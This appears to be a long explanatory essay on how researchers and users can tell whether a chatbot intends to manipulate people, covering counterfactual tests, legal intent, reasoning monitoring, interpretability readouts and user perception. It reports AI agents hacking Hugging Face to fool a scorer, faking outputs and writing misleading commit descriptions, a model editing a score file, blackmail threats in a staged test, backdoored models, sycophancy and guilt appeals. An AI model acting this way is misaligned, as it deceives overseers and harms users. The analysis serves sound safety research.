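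The chatbot might be trying to keep the user subscribed, prolong the conversation, or help the user sleep. Each possible aim needs a separate test in which that outcome is guaranteed.

| Possible aim | What to guarantee | When to suspect that aim |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the subscription | The account is prepaid for a year and cannot end sooner | The appeals become rarer |
| Prolong the conversation | The user will stay and talk for another hour in any case | The appeals become rarer |
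| Help the user sleep | The user now sleeps well without the app | The appeals give way to a friendly goodbye |

The researcher should generate many replies in each condition, because chatbots vary their answers by chance. The test also needs a control condition that adds an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as "The account has a blue icon." Suppose the chatbot makes a guilt appeal in 60 of 100 replies to the original conversation, 52 with the irrelevant sentence and 15 with the prepaid-account guarantee. Of the 45-point drop, the guarantee then accounts for 37 points, because the irrelevant sentence alone produced a drop of 8. The researcher should also check, in a separate copy of the conversation, that the chatbot understood the guarantee.

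Asking the chatbot whether it meant to cause guilt would not be a reliable test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers inserted words into Claude Opus 4.1's response and, by altering its internal activity, got it to claim that it had intended them.

If the appeals continue when each outcome is guaranteed separately, a habit becomes the more likely explanation, but the chatbot could still have had two aims. Suppose that the subscription is worth 1, as before, and that another hour of conversation is worth 0.5. Pressure raises the probability of that hour from 0.2 to 0.8, which is worth an extra 0.3 to the chatbot, more than the 0.1 that applying pressure subtracts. Either aim is enough to justify the appeals, so they will stop only if both the subscription and the hour are guaranteed. Ward and colleagues allow for this by letting Y contain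 several outcomes, but they admit that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

If the appeals stop, the chatbot may still have been making them out of habit. As with the chatbot that treated gullible users differently, training could have tied the behaviour to a cue, here any sign that the user is free to leave. Even a thermostat passes a simple version of the test, since it stops heating once something else has warmed the room. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition covers "a very broad range of systems", and they think the definition suits a system better the more that system resembles a rational agent.

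A further problem with the sleep condition is that if the user now sleeps well without the app, the reminder about sleep no longer makes sense, so a model merely writing plausible dialogue would drop it too.

An unfamiliar guarantee, such as an employer having paid for the app until 2031, makes a trained habit a less likely explanation. Evidence of intent also builds up if the chatbot keeps changing its methods to suit the same aim. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on the safety of autonomous systems, also builds up evidence gradually. Its method scores how intentional an agent's behaviour looks and checks whether the agent had enough influence over the outcome to justify a conclusion. If the result is unclear, the method generates and tests similar scenarios until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches a set number of scenarios.

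Such testing could not show whether the aim belonged to the model or to a character it was playing. A model that plays a scheming companion convincingly will have the companion stop scheming once it gets what it wants, because characters in stories do that. The difference may not matter much to the user, who reads the same words either way. It matters more for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a different system prompt might remove the character along with its aims.

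The definition also assumes that the system acts on a model of cause and effect, and that the researcher knows roughly what that model is. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models meet this assumption. If a chatbot has no expectation about how guilt affects people, there is no answer to which effect it intended, although its replies may still change in ways that look purposeful.

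### Effects that the chatbot foresees but does not want

A chatbot that pressures people to stay may also leave them distressed. Unless the distress helps to keep them, Ward and colleagues' definition treats it like Alice's car. The law is often stricter. Ashton, who bases his definitions mainly on English and American criminal law, separates direct intent, where a person aims for a result, from oblique intent, where the result is an almost certain side effect of what they aim for. In the standard example, a man plants a bomb on an insured aircraft to collect the payout. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. A court may treat this as seriously as if he had wanted them dead.

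The relevant probability is the chance of the side effect if the plan succeeds. A bomber whose bomb works only one time in ten is not excused, because the passengers are still almost certain to die if it goes off. Intent also depends on the bomber's own beliefs, so it is the same if the police have sold him a fake bomb that he thinks might work.

An agent directly intends the means it uses to reach a goal, as well as the goal itself. Ashton cites a defendant who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court still found that the defendant had intended to corrupt an official. Likewise, a chatbot that makes a subscriber feel guilty in order to keep them would directly intend the guilt. De Freitas and colleagues found that guilt did not explain why people stayed after guilt-inducing replies, but a chatbot that expected guilt to work would still intend to cause it, even if that expectation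 was wrong.

Distress that doesn't help the chatbot keep the user is harder to classify. If the chatbot expected distress in almost every case, the distress would be obliquely intended. If it expected distress in one user out of twenty, the nearest legal category would be recklessness, which means consciously taking an unreasonable risk.

The scale of a chatbot's use complicates this. Ashton points out that when an automated system repeats an action many times, a tiny chance of harm can become a high chance that somebody gets hurt. If a reply seriously harms one user in 10,000 and the app sends it to 50,000 people, the chance of harming at least one of them is about 99.3%. A company with those figures could be almost certain that someone would be harmed. The company doesn't know whom it will harm, but the bomber may not know his passengers' names either, so it is debatable whether this should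 count as oblique intent.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad if read literally. It requires that the agent had a choice, could observe or infer the result, and could foresee causing it. The agent must also have aimed at the result, but an "implicit" aim is enough, and the agent has one whenever some other available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as what courts do when they infer a purpose from conduct. But it would mean that Bob directly intends to destroy Alice's car, because leaving the garage alone would have been safer for the car. Nearly every foreseen side effect would become an aim, and the distinction between direct and oblique intent would largely disappear. It is better to treat the availability of a safer action as evidence of an aim, which the agent's other behaviour can outweigh.

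A practical advantage of testing for oblique intent is that evaluators don't have to work out exactly what the chatbot was trying to achieve. They do have to show that it foresaw the effect. Ashton notes that some learning algorithms choose actions well without ever explicitly predicting the results. A chatbot that learned to plead because pleading was rewarded may work this way, and would then have neither kind of intent toward the people it upsets. The company may have both kinds if it has seen in its own tests that the pleading keeps subscribers and distresses them.

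## What a model's reasoning, internal activity and confessions show about intent

A chatbot that expects its pleading to cause distress and one that pleads out of habit differ in what happens before they reply. Behavioural tests reveal this difference only indirectly. Researchers can look more closely by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and developers can measure a model's internal activity while it runs. Most users can only ask the chatbot what it was trying to do, and its answer is usually weaker evidence than its written reasoning or internal activity.

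### Plans in the written reasoning

Suppose the reasoning behind the subscription reply contained the sentence "Mentioning their sleep will make them feel guilty, and then they won't cancel." This would be strong evidence of intent, because it gives an effect on the user as the reason for the reply, and a model that pleads only out of habit would be unlikely to write it. The reasoning also helps produce the reply, since the model continues from its own text. In the October 2026 experiment that added sentences to models' reasoning, a single sentence often changed what the model did next. A researcher could therefore delete the sentence about guilt, have the model continue many times from the shortened reasoning, and check whether it mentions sleep less often.

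A written plan can still mislead, because it may be a rationalisation, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, or may belong to a character the model is playing.

The absence of a written plan is much weaker evidence than its presence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that in 1,000 conversations with guilt appeals, the model planned the appeal in 100 and wrote the plan down in 30 of those. Suppose also that similar text appears in 9 of the 900 conversations without a plan. Of the 39 conversations with such text, 30 involved a real plan, or 77%. Of the 961 without it, 70 still involved a plan, or 7%, which is only slightly below the 10% rate across all the conversations. The absence of a written plan would be stronger evidence if models nearly always wrote their plans down. If they did so in 90 of the 100 cases, the 7% would fall to about 1%.

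METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, relied partly on what was missing from the model's reasoning when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The cases of cheating showed that GPT-5 often left incriminating things in its reasoning, which made the lack of references to deliberate underperformance more informative.

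Newer models may do this less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to contain incriminating information. These findings are not evidence that Astra hides plans from customers, since they come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely to break safety restrictions overall. But reasoning that contains nothing incriminating is weaker evidence of innocence from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond written reasoning.

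### Motives in OpenAI's logs

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (models that carry out tasks by running commands) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's early account, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, the agents wanted to steal solutions to the tasks.

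METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a different main motive, concluding that the agents wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

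The agents' behaviour would have been hard to explain without their reasoning. Many of them had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended. Within hours they had found a way to generate the flags without solving anything, yet they spent days on elaborate schemes to make a flag look honestly won. Their reasoning shows that they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so an investigator who knew only how the scorer worked could easily have misread what the agents were trying to do.

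METR also had AI models label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most new arrivals. The models labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping fellow agents. When they had to choose one main motive per agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. The early account was therefore more incomplete than wrong, and some agents may not have had a precise goal.

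These labels deserve some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the output of some commands, although every case METR found was a small test. The agents showed no comparable sign of disguising their reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If that is right, a developer who rewarded respectable-looking reasoning would make that reasoning unreliable as evidence.

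The investigators searched the transcripts for plans to deceive people and found only rare, weak examples. But one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository under the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". Redwood's Greenblatt (2026) says misleading descriptions like this are representative of the most severe cases. The description would have misled a reader at Hugging Face whether or not the agent had written down a plan to deceive, so a search for stated plans can miss deceptive messages.

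The agents put pressure on one another more openly. Some recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. When one recruit tried to delay, another agent told it that the result "saves hundreds" and asked it to "please honor commit". In its reasoning, the recruit brought up fairness and appears to have agreed in the end. A customer who received such a message from a chatbot might well feel manipulated.

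But these were agents working on a task, not chatbots talking with customers. They had days to work toward a winning score, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. METR's work suggests that investigators can recover motives from a model's reasoning when it pursues a hard goal at length. It offers little help in estimating how often a companion chatbot has such a motive.

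### Looking for a concept inside a model

Each layer, or processing stage, of a model produces a long list of numbers for every word in a text. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program like the one that read the Othello board, to predict from those numbers whether the user feels guilty. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a complex probe might compute the answer from traces of the input, and a message such as "now I feel awful" would leave many traces. The researchers would therefore have to edit the numbers as well, as in the Othello study.

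Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce another method, the Jacobian lens. For every word in a model's vocabulary, it finds the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to say that word at some later point. For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the word in position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same word or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier list would alter the later one. E is the average over positions and over a thousand samples of text. Every word gets a score when the model's current activity is multiplied by J_ℓ and then put through the step that normally turns the last layer into word choices. The highest-scoring words are the readout. Because J_ℓ is an average,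 the readout reflects what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to talk about, not its effect in one particular text.

The readout can include words that the model never writes. Anthropic's summary of this research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives an example in which Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Claude answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readout along the way. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". A model can evidently take a step without writing it down, which also supports the point about what written reasoning leaves out.

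In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planning to shut the model down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the readout, along with "fake" and "fictional". Any attentive reader of those emails would think of blackmail, so the word alone shows only that the model recognised the possibility. Without intervention, the model never attempted blackmail, but it sometimes threatened it when the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with suspecting a test. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on that suspicion, unless the suppression also disturbed something else.

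In another case, from a pre-release audit, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file of scores. The word "manipulation" appeared in the readout as it typed the false numbers, though it was manipulating data rather than a person. In a companion app, the same word might appear in the readout because the user is describing a manipulative ex-boyfriend.

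A model can also represent something about the user that the user has not noticed. When somebody mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medicine, apparently without realising the danger, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in Claude's internal activity while it was still reading the message. A chatbot would need this sort of awareness both to protect a vulnerable user and to exploit one.

### From a concept to a goal

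A chatbot can represent guilt without treating it as a way to keep the user. A readout of "guilt", "leave" and "subscription" would fit a model planning a guilt trip and a model trying to avoid one equally well. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word, though Gurnee and colleagues also describe extensions to phrases.

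An experiment with poetry comes closer to finding a goal. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it plans the rhyme in advance, and the rhyming word appears in the readout at the start of the line. If researchers swap in a different word, the whole line changes. The model represents an outcome and chooses the earlier words to reach it. For the subscription chatbot, a researcher could look for an outcome such as "stay", replace it with "goodbye", and see whether the guilt appeal disappears. If the appeal also stopped once the user was certain to stay, as in the counterfactual test, the case for intent would be much stronger than one based on a readout alone.

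Similar experiments might help distinguish habits from deliberate choices. The patterns that the lens finds, which Anthropic calls the J-space, make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude misidentified the language of a Spanish passage but still continued it in fluent Spanish. A habitual guilt appeal might also survive such interference, but one that depended on recalling the user's remark, predicting guilt and connecting that guilt with the cancellation probably would not.

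Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have a small set of concepts that they can report, keep active on request and use in reasoning, while most of their processing doesn't involve these concepts. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. They do not claim that models share the brain's architecture, and they take no position on whether models experience anything. They also say that the lens they use to detect these concepts captures them only approximately and incompletely, so a word's absence from its output is weak evidence that the model isn't using that concept.

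The clearest signs of hidden aims come from models that researchers deliberately trained to behave badly. When a model trained to write subtly sabotaged code began answering an ordinary coding request, the readout included "secretly" and "deliberately". Nothing similar appeared in an unmodified model. In another model, trained to cater to the biases of the programs that score replies, the readout included "reward" and "bias". If "reward" appeared just as a chatbot trained on feedback encouraged a gullible user to gamble, that would suggest the encouragement was strategic rather than habitual. But these researchers knew what to look for, and an aim that nobody planted would be harder to recognise.

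### Eugene Torres and the chatbot's confession

In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported the best-known confession by a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, had been talking to ChatGPT about the idea that reality is a simulation. It told him he was trapped in a false world and encouraged him to stop taking his medication and see less of other people. When he suspected it was lying and confronted it, ChatGPT answered, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It said it had wanted to break him, had done the same to twelve other people, and was now reforming itself. It urged him to alert OpenAI and the press.

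The earlier messages gave Torres good reason to say that the chatbot had pushed him toward harm. Its confession is almost no evidence of its purpose. A chatbot has no record of its conversations with other users, so it had no basis for its claim about twelve other victims. Its claim that it had wanted to break him appeared in the same reply and deserves no more trust.

ChatGPT probably confessed because a confession fit the story. By then the conversation was about a system that deceived people and a man who had begun to see through it. In fiction, the villain often confesses at this point, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction is likely to produce a confession too. Feedback training may have had the same effect, since accepting the accusation meant agreeing with the user. ChatGPT told Torres that he was the first to survive its deception and the only one who could protect others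 from it. Jared Moore, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Hill that this was still sycophancy. The confession also pushed Torres further by giving him another mission. He believed the confession and kept talking to ChatGPT.

A researcher with the transcript could test whether such a confession is good evidence of intent. They could continue copies of the same conversation with the opposite question, "You were sincere with me all along, weren't you?" If the chatbot agrees just as readily, its answer depends on the question and not on its past motives. The researcher could also give the transcript to a different model and have it reply in ChatGPT's place. If that model confesses in much the same terms, ChatGPT could have produced its confession from the transcript alone, which the user can also read. A denial would need the same checks, since a company can train its chatbot to deny manipulating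 anyone.

### When a model can report on itself

Language models can sometimes report accurately on their own activity. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Before it answered, "soccer" ranked first in a readout of its internal activity. When they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude reported that it had been thinking of rugby, so its answer came from the activity they had edited. In another test, they told Claude that they might have put a thought into its mind, and it correctly identified the thought as lightning, as it did with many other concepts.

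In an earlier version of this test, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the inserted concept only about 20% of the time, even with the best settings. The ability to report on internal activity therefore seems real but unreliable, and it is easiest to demonstrate for a single concept that is active when the question is asked.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It said it had carried the one, which is how people usually explain such a sum, but its internal activity showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. People have also written many explanations of why they manipulated somebody, so a chatbot asked why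 it manipulated a user could draw on those, whatever happened inside it.

Torres needed to know the motive behind a long series of earlier replies, which is a very different task from naming a sport. Anthropic also found that Claude is worse at reporting activity outside the J-space. If habits operate largely outside it, as the Spanish passage suggests, a model may be especially poor at reporting them. A chatbot that influences people through habit, without a plan, could wrongly confess to a plan in one conversation and wrongly deny any influence in the next.

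### Evidence from ordinary conversations

Written reasoning and internal measurements would be much more convincing together than separately. A stated plan to use guilt connects a means to an end, which a list of words does not. Editing the model's internal activity can then show whether that plan affected the reply or merely accompanied it. If both kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion, a confession would add very little.

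None of the evidence above combines them for a chatbot talking with a customer. METR's transcripts come from a hacking benchmark. Anthropic's most relevant results come from staged emails, a pre-release audit and models with planted faults. Torres's conversation was an ordinary one, but the evidence it offers about intent is the chatbot's confession.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) comes somewhat closer to everyday use, though it examined only what models wrote. The researchers looked for ten kinds of covert influence, including emotional manipulation and hidden advertising, and tested three publicly available models for each. Every model produced at least one example of the kind it was tested for. xAI's Grok 3, for instance, told a user who worried about having ordered a family-size pizza that they were "drowning in grease and self-indulgence". The researchers wrote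 their questions to provoke such replies and did not try to measure how common they are. They call these patterns "hidden intentions", but the term includes patterns that arise from training without anyone designing them. Their method could not show whether any model intended to influence the user.

They also tested whether other programs could detect such influence automatically, and found that false alarms become a serious problem when the influence is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain planned manipulation, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 90 conversations correctly and 999 incorrectly, so only about 8% of its alarms will be right. Using larger models or reasoning models as detectors did not solve this. A company that scanned its chats for written plans or suspicious internal activity would have the same problem.

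OpenAI says it now monitors the released version of GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, such as a web browser. That description does not mention plain conversation, where a companion chatbot would plead with a user to stay. When a user complains about such a conversation, the company could read any reasoning it has kept and rerun the model on the same text while measuring the model's internal activity. The user can usually only ask the chatbot about its behaviour.

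## How users come to feel manipulated

People who ask a chatbot whether it manipulated them usually suspect that it did. To reach that suspicion, the subscriber in the example has to notice the remark about sleep, take it as an attempt to change their mind, imagine a motive, and decide whose it was. The subscriber can observe only the remark. The other steps depend on what they already believe about persuasion, chatbots and the company, so two people can read the same reply and make different accusations, or none.

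### What people know about persuaders

Consumer researchers first described these steps for advertisements and sales talk. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994) that people build up beliefs throughout their lives about how others try to influence them. When someone tries to persuade them, they combine these beliefs with what they know about the subject and the persuader. A shopper who hears that only two coats are left may know something about coats, the shop, and the trick of hurrying customers.

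Friestad and Wright separate what a person can observe, such as an advertisement, from the persuasion attempt, which is the person's idea of the strategy behind it. The "agent" in their model is whoever the person thinks is responsible for that strategy. The model therefore describes how people form beliefs about a persuader, whether or not those beliefs are true.

With a chatbot, people usually know least about the persuader. Most adults can recognise a guilt trip, but they have little idea what is behind a chatbot's words. A car salesman who flatters a customer chooses the words, speaks them and earns the commission. When a companion app sends a subscriber a plea, the company earns the money, a model produces the words and a character appears to speak them, and possibly nobody chose to make the plea.

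Recognising a tactic changes how a person responds to it. Someone who sees a compliment as a sales technique pays attention to the technique instead of enjoying the compliment. With a companion chatbot, this can also change how a person interprets months of earlier conversation. A subscriber who decides that the remark about sleep was a retention tactic may begin to doubt the chatbot's earlier questions about their sleep too. They may be right, but their conclusion about one reply is weak evidence about the others.

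People can recognise persuasion without feeling manipulated, as when they see an advertisement and know it is meant to sell them something. In *When Attention-Getting Advertising Tactics Elicit Consumer Inferences of Manipulative Intent* (1995), Margaret Campbell studied when people infer that an advertiser is using unfair means. She proposed that people compare what they and the advertiser each put in and get out, and are more likely to infer manipulation if the advertiser seems to have the better deal. In her experiments, this inference made the advertising less persuasive.

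If chatbot users reason in the same way, they should object to attempts to influence them that take their time or money or make them uncomfortable, and overlook attempts that seem to benefit them. They might also suspect manipulation in an unwelcome reply that contains no attempt to influence them.

### Eleven pairs of replies

The interviews by Shi and colleagues show these steps in more detail. The researchers interviewed 34 people on Zoom for 60 to 90 minutes each. All were aged 18 to 29 and had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month. The recruitment notice did not mention manipulation, but the interviewers asked about it. The researchers wrote eleven scenarios based on earlier literature and 482 reported incidents. For each one, participants compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one, said which they preferred, and discussed who was responsible.

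Participants recognised about 7.5 of the eleven manipulative patterns on average, and individual scores ranged from 2 to 11. The table gives the counts for six of the patterns.

| What the chatbot did | Participants who recognised it, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Played a Disney princess and became sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 |
| Recommended particular Amazon products in advice about sleep | 31 |
| Posed as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 |
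| Gave a needlessly long answer about a bug in some code | 19 |
| Estimated the user's IQ at 130 to 140 after a request for no flattery | 17 |
| Summarised an article from behind a paywall | 15 |

The other five patterns were agreement with a risky decision, a slanted answer about an election, sudden intimate questions, inferences from things the user had confided earlier, and invented academic references. If the average of 7.5 is right, about 23 people recognised each of these.

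Participants often recognised a pattern because the chatbot had broken a familiar rule, for example by claiming a professional licence. They also flagged one-sided or commercial content, prying questions, displays of expertise, and praise without reasons. Wasted time also made them suspicious, as Campbell's theory would predict. One complained that the long answer about the code was "just wasting my time". When a reply got in their way, participants were more inclined to think somebody had designed it to.

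Experience helped some of them, who had built up a little persuasion knowledge about chatbots in particular. One woman spotted the invented references because ChatGPT had often given her links that did not match its claims. Another participant distrusted the product recommendations after receiving "random Amazon links" in an earlier chat.

The counts depend partly on the scenarios, not only on people's ability to detect influence. Nearly anyone would object to a sexual message to a child, whether or not it swayed the child. A summary of a paywalled article may wrong the publisher, but it hardly pushes the reader toward anything, so the 19 people who saw no manipulation there were not obviously mistaken. Each pattern appeared in only one scenario, so it is unclear whether people missed the padding in the coding answer because padding is hard to notice or because they knew little about code.

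A more serious gap is that Shi and colleagues do not report how often participants called the neutral replies manipulative. This makes it hard to tell how accurate the judgements were, because someone who distrusted everything a chatbot wrote could have scored eleven out of eleven.

Participants also had an advantage over ordinary users because they could compare the two replies. In one scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and a participant found this "heart-warming". Then she read the more responsible alternative, which an ordinary user would not have seen. She wondered "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt deceived by the first reply.

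The paper's totals also conflict. Participants recognised an average of 7.5 patterns each, which works out to about 255 of a possible 374 recognitions, or 68%. But the later analysis of which replies people preferred uses 310 recognitions, or 83%, and the number of people who recognised the flattery about IQ rises from 17 to 25. The later figures may include people who saw the manipulation only after reflection or an explanation, which would fit the interviews, but Shi and colleagues don't give this as the reason.

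### From a suspicious reply to a culprit

Participants who agreed that a reply was manipulative still disagreed about who was responsible. For the fake counsellor, 22 of the 34 blamed the company, 8 the model, 2 the user and 2 nobody. For the invented references, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. Six people blamed the user in the flattery scenario, and one participant explained that users "just blindly trust" the chatbot.

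Participants seem to have assigned blame according to how deliberate each reply looked. A false claim to have a licence may look like a deception that somebody approved, and a false reference like a malfunction. Participants had no evidence about how the chatbot had produced either reply. A model can claim to have a licence because it is continuing a scene with a therapist in it, just as it can invent a reference because academic writing contains references. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Another said, "I don't know who to blame - it just feels wrong", which probably fit the evidence best.

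Shi and colleagues also found that people who regarded a reply as deceptive often blamed deliberate design, while people who found it normal more often blamed the model or the user. In these interviews, feeling deceived apparently encouraged people to believe that someone had planned the deception, although none of them had learned anything about a plan. A user's certainty that the company did it on purpose may therefore reflect how strongly they feel more than what they know about the company's intent.

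Some participants explained the chatbot's replies as attempts to persuade them. Others insisted that it only predicted text. A third group accepted that it had no inner life but still described its replies as if it cared or felt disappointed.

Shi and colleagues suggest that people who think a chatbot wants to persuade them may lower their defences, as they might with a person. This seems doubtful, because in Friestad and Wright's model people who detect a persuasive motive have a reason to be on guard. The suggestion is more plausible for people who think a chatbot has a mind but don't think it wants anything from them. The impression that a companion chatbot has a mind may lead someone to trust it, because it seems to care, and later to accuse it of scheming.

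### Crediting a chatbot with a mind

Psychologists call this mind attribution, which means crediting a system with beliefs, feelings, goals or intentions. It is common. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). About two thirds thought it at least possible that ChatGPT has subjective experience, and people who used it more rated that possibility higher.

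Freire and colleagues explain in their review that research on how people perceive minds often separates the capacity to feel from the capacity to plan and act. A user might believe that a chatbot feels lonely without suspecting it of any plan, or think that it schemes but feels nothing. Colombatto and Fleming's figure concerns experience, so it does not show how many people would believe that a chatbot meant to manipulate them.

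The way others describe chatbots can change how much of a mind people see in them. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2026), by Chen, Kim and colleagues, reports a November 2024 experiment with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of computing. Participants watched either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video explained what they are useful for, and the companion video described them as possible social partners with intentions of their own. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, feeling tired and having intentions.

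People who had watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not change the ratings, so briefly explaining how the technology works may not be enough to make people see less of a mind in it. The same pattern appeared nine months later in a second study of 604 people. There, the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves, which suggests it still made them more careful.

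Some of the increase may come from participants repeating what they had just heard in the companion video, that models can have intentions. But companies that sell companion apps give their customers much the same message. If it affects customers as it did participants, advertising a chatbot as a friend who cares could make them more likely to see motives in it, including bad ones.

None of these studies directly measures whether people who feel manipulated by a chatbot's reply believe the model intended to manipulate them. Chen and colleagues come close by asking about intentions, but they asked about language models in general. A person can believe that models have intentions and still think that a particular reply was an accident. Campbell studied what people inferred from particular messages, but the intent was an advertiser's. Shi and colleagues asked about manipulation and responsibility,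 and participants brought up intent in their own words. To find out how often feeling manipulated involves a belief in the model's own intent, researchers would have to ask about individual replies, and ask about the model and the company separately.

### Why people miss a push

People who don't think anyone is trying to persuade them have little reason to look for a tactic. Unlike an advertiser, a chatbot that has just helped with a tax form seems to have no stake in the next answer. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif et al., 2026) reviews research in which users regard chatbots as "neutral" or "objective". One of Shi's participants called a possibly biased suggestion "objective fact". Another said of the IQ estimate that she would "immediately assume that the AI is right".

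Both of these participants rated their own knowledge of AI as low, but Shi and colleagues found no clear relationship between self-rated knowledge and recognition across the whole group. Knowing a subject well may also help less than one would expect. Ghosh and colleagues describe users who can catch a chatbot's errors in their own field but still trust it in fields they cannot check.

Manipulation is also harder to notice when it looks like friendliness, because people expect friendliness. Several participants took lavish compliments as ordinary politeness and long answers as thoroughness. Others paid attention only to whether the reply contained the correct answer, and if it did, "everything was fine".

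One participant who noticed the slant in the election answer admitted that someone on the other side would "be happy and believe it". Bias is easier to notice when it goes against one's own views. A sycophantic chatbot adjusts to each user's views, so its users rarely notice bias this way. According to Ghosh and colleagues, an experiment by Cheng and others found that such chatbots validated people almost 50% more than other humans did, and that users preferred and trusted them more. This fits Campbell's theory, because a user who receives praise seems to benefit without giving anything up.

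Distrust does not necessarily protect people either. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people each talk with one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. The chatbots covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and thought it less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to donate more. The researchers had predicted that the optimistic chatbots would raise more money.

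This result is tentative because the eight personalities taken together had no effect on decisions. Having a low opinion of a chatbot is also different from feeling manipulated by it. Still, the result suggests that a user who says "I never trusted it, so it didn't influence me" could be wrong. Genç and colleagues think the pessimistic chatbots may have influenced people by putting them in a bad mood, which people can easily blame on the sad subject.

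Some people recognise manipulation and don't mind it. Shi's participants recognised manipulation in 310 cases and preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of them. One described flattery as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Such users would probably never complain, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that users noticed nothing.

### Why people see intent that is not there

People may have evolved to make the opposite mistake. Freire and colleagues describe a theory by Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, that people detect agents too readily. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator wastes a little energy, but mistaking a predator for a bush can be fatal. If the second mistake is 20 times as harmful as the first, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. People who inherited this bias would often run from bushes.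 A later version of the theory adds that people also read purpose into ambiguous events.

This is a conjecture about evolution, and the harms it describes justify caution more than belief. A user who thinks there is a 5% chance that a chatbot is steering them has good reason to check its advice, but not to accuse it of having a plan.

Language makes the mistake easier. People attributed understanding even to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple early chatbot, and researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think that knowing the text came from a computer may not prevent it. Even grammar may contribute, since a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker.

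AI researchers can make the same mistake. *Lessons from a Chimp* criticises the term "evaluation awareness", as well as the claim of spontaneous deception. Researchers applied the term to models that could identify test transcripts more accurately than chance. A model can do this from the transcripts' style, much as a spam filter sorts email, without being aware of anything.

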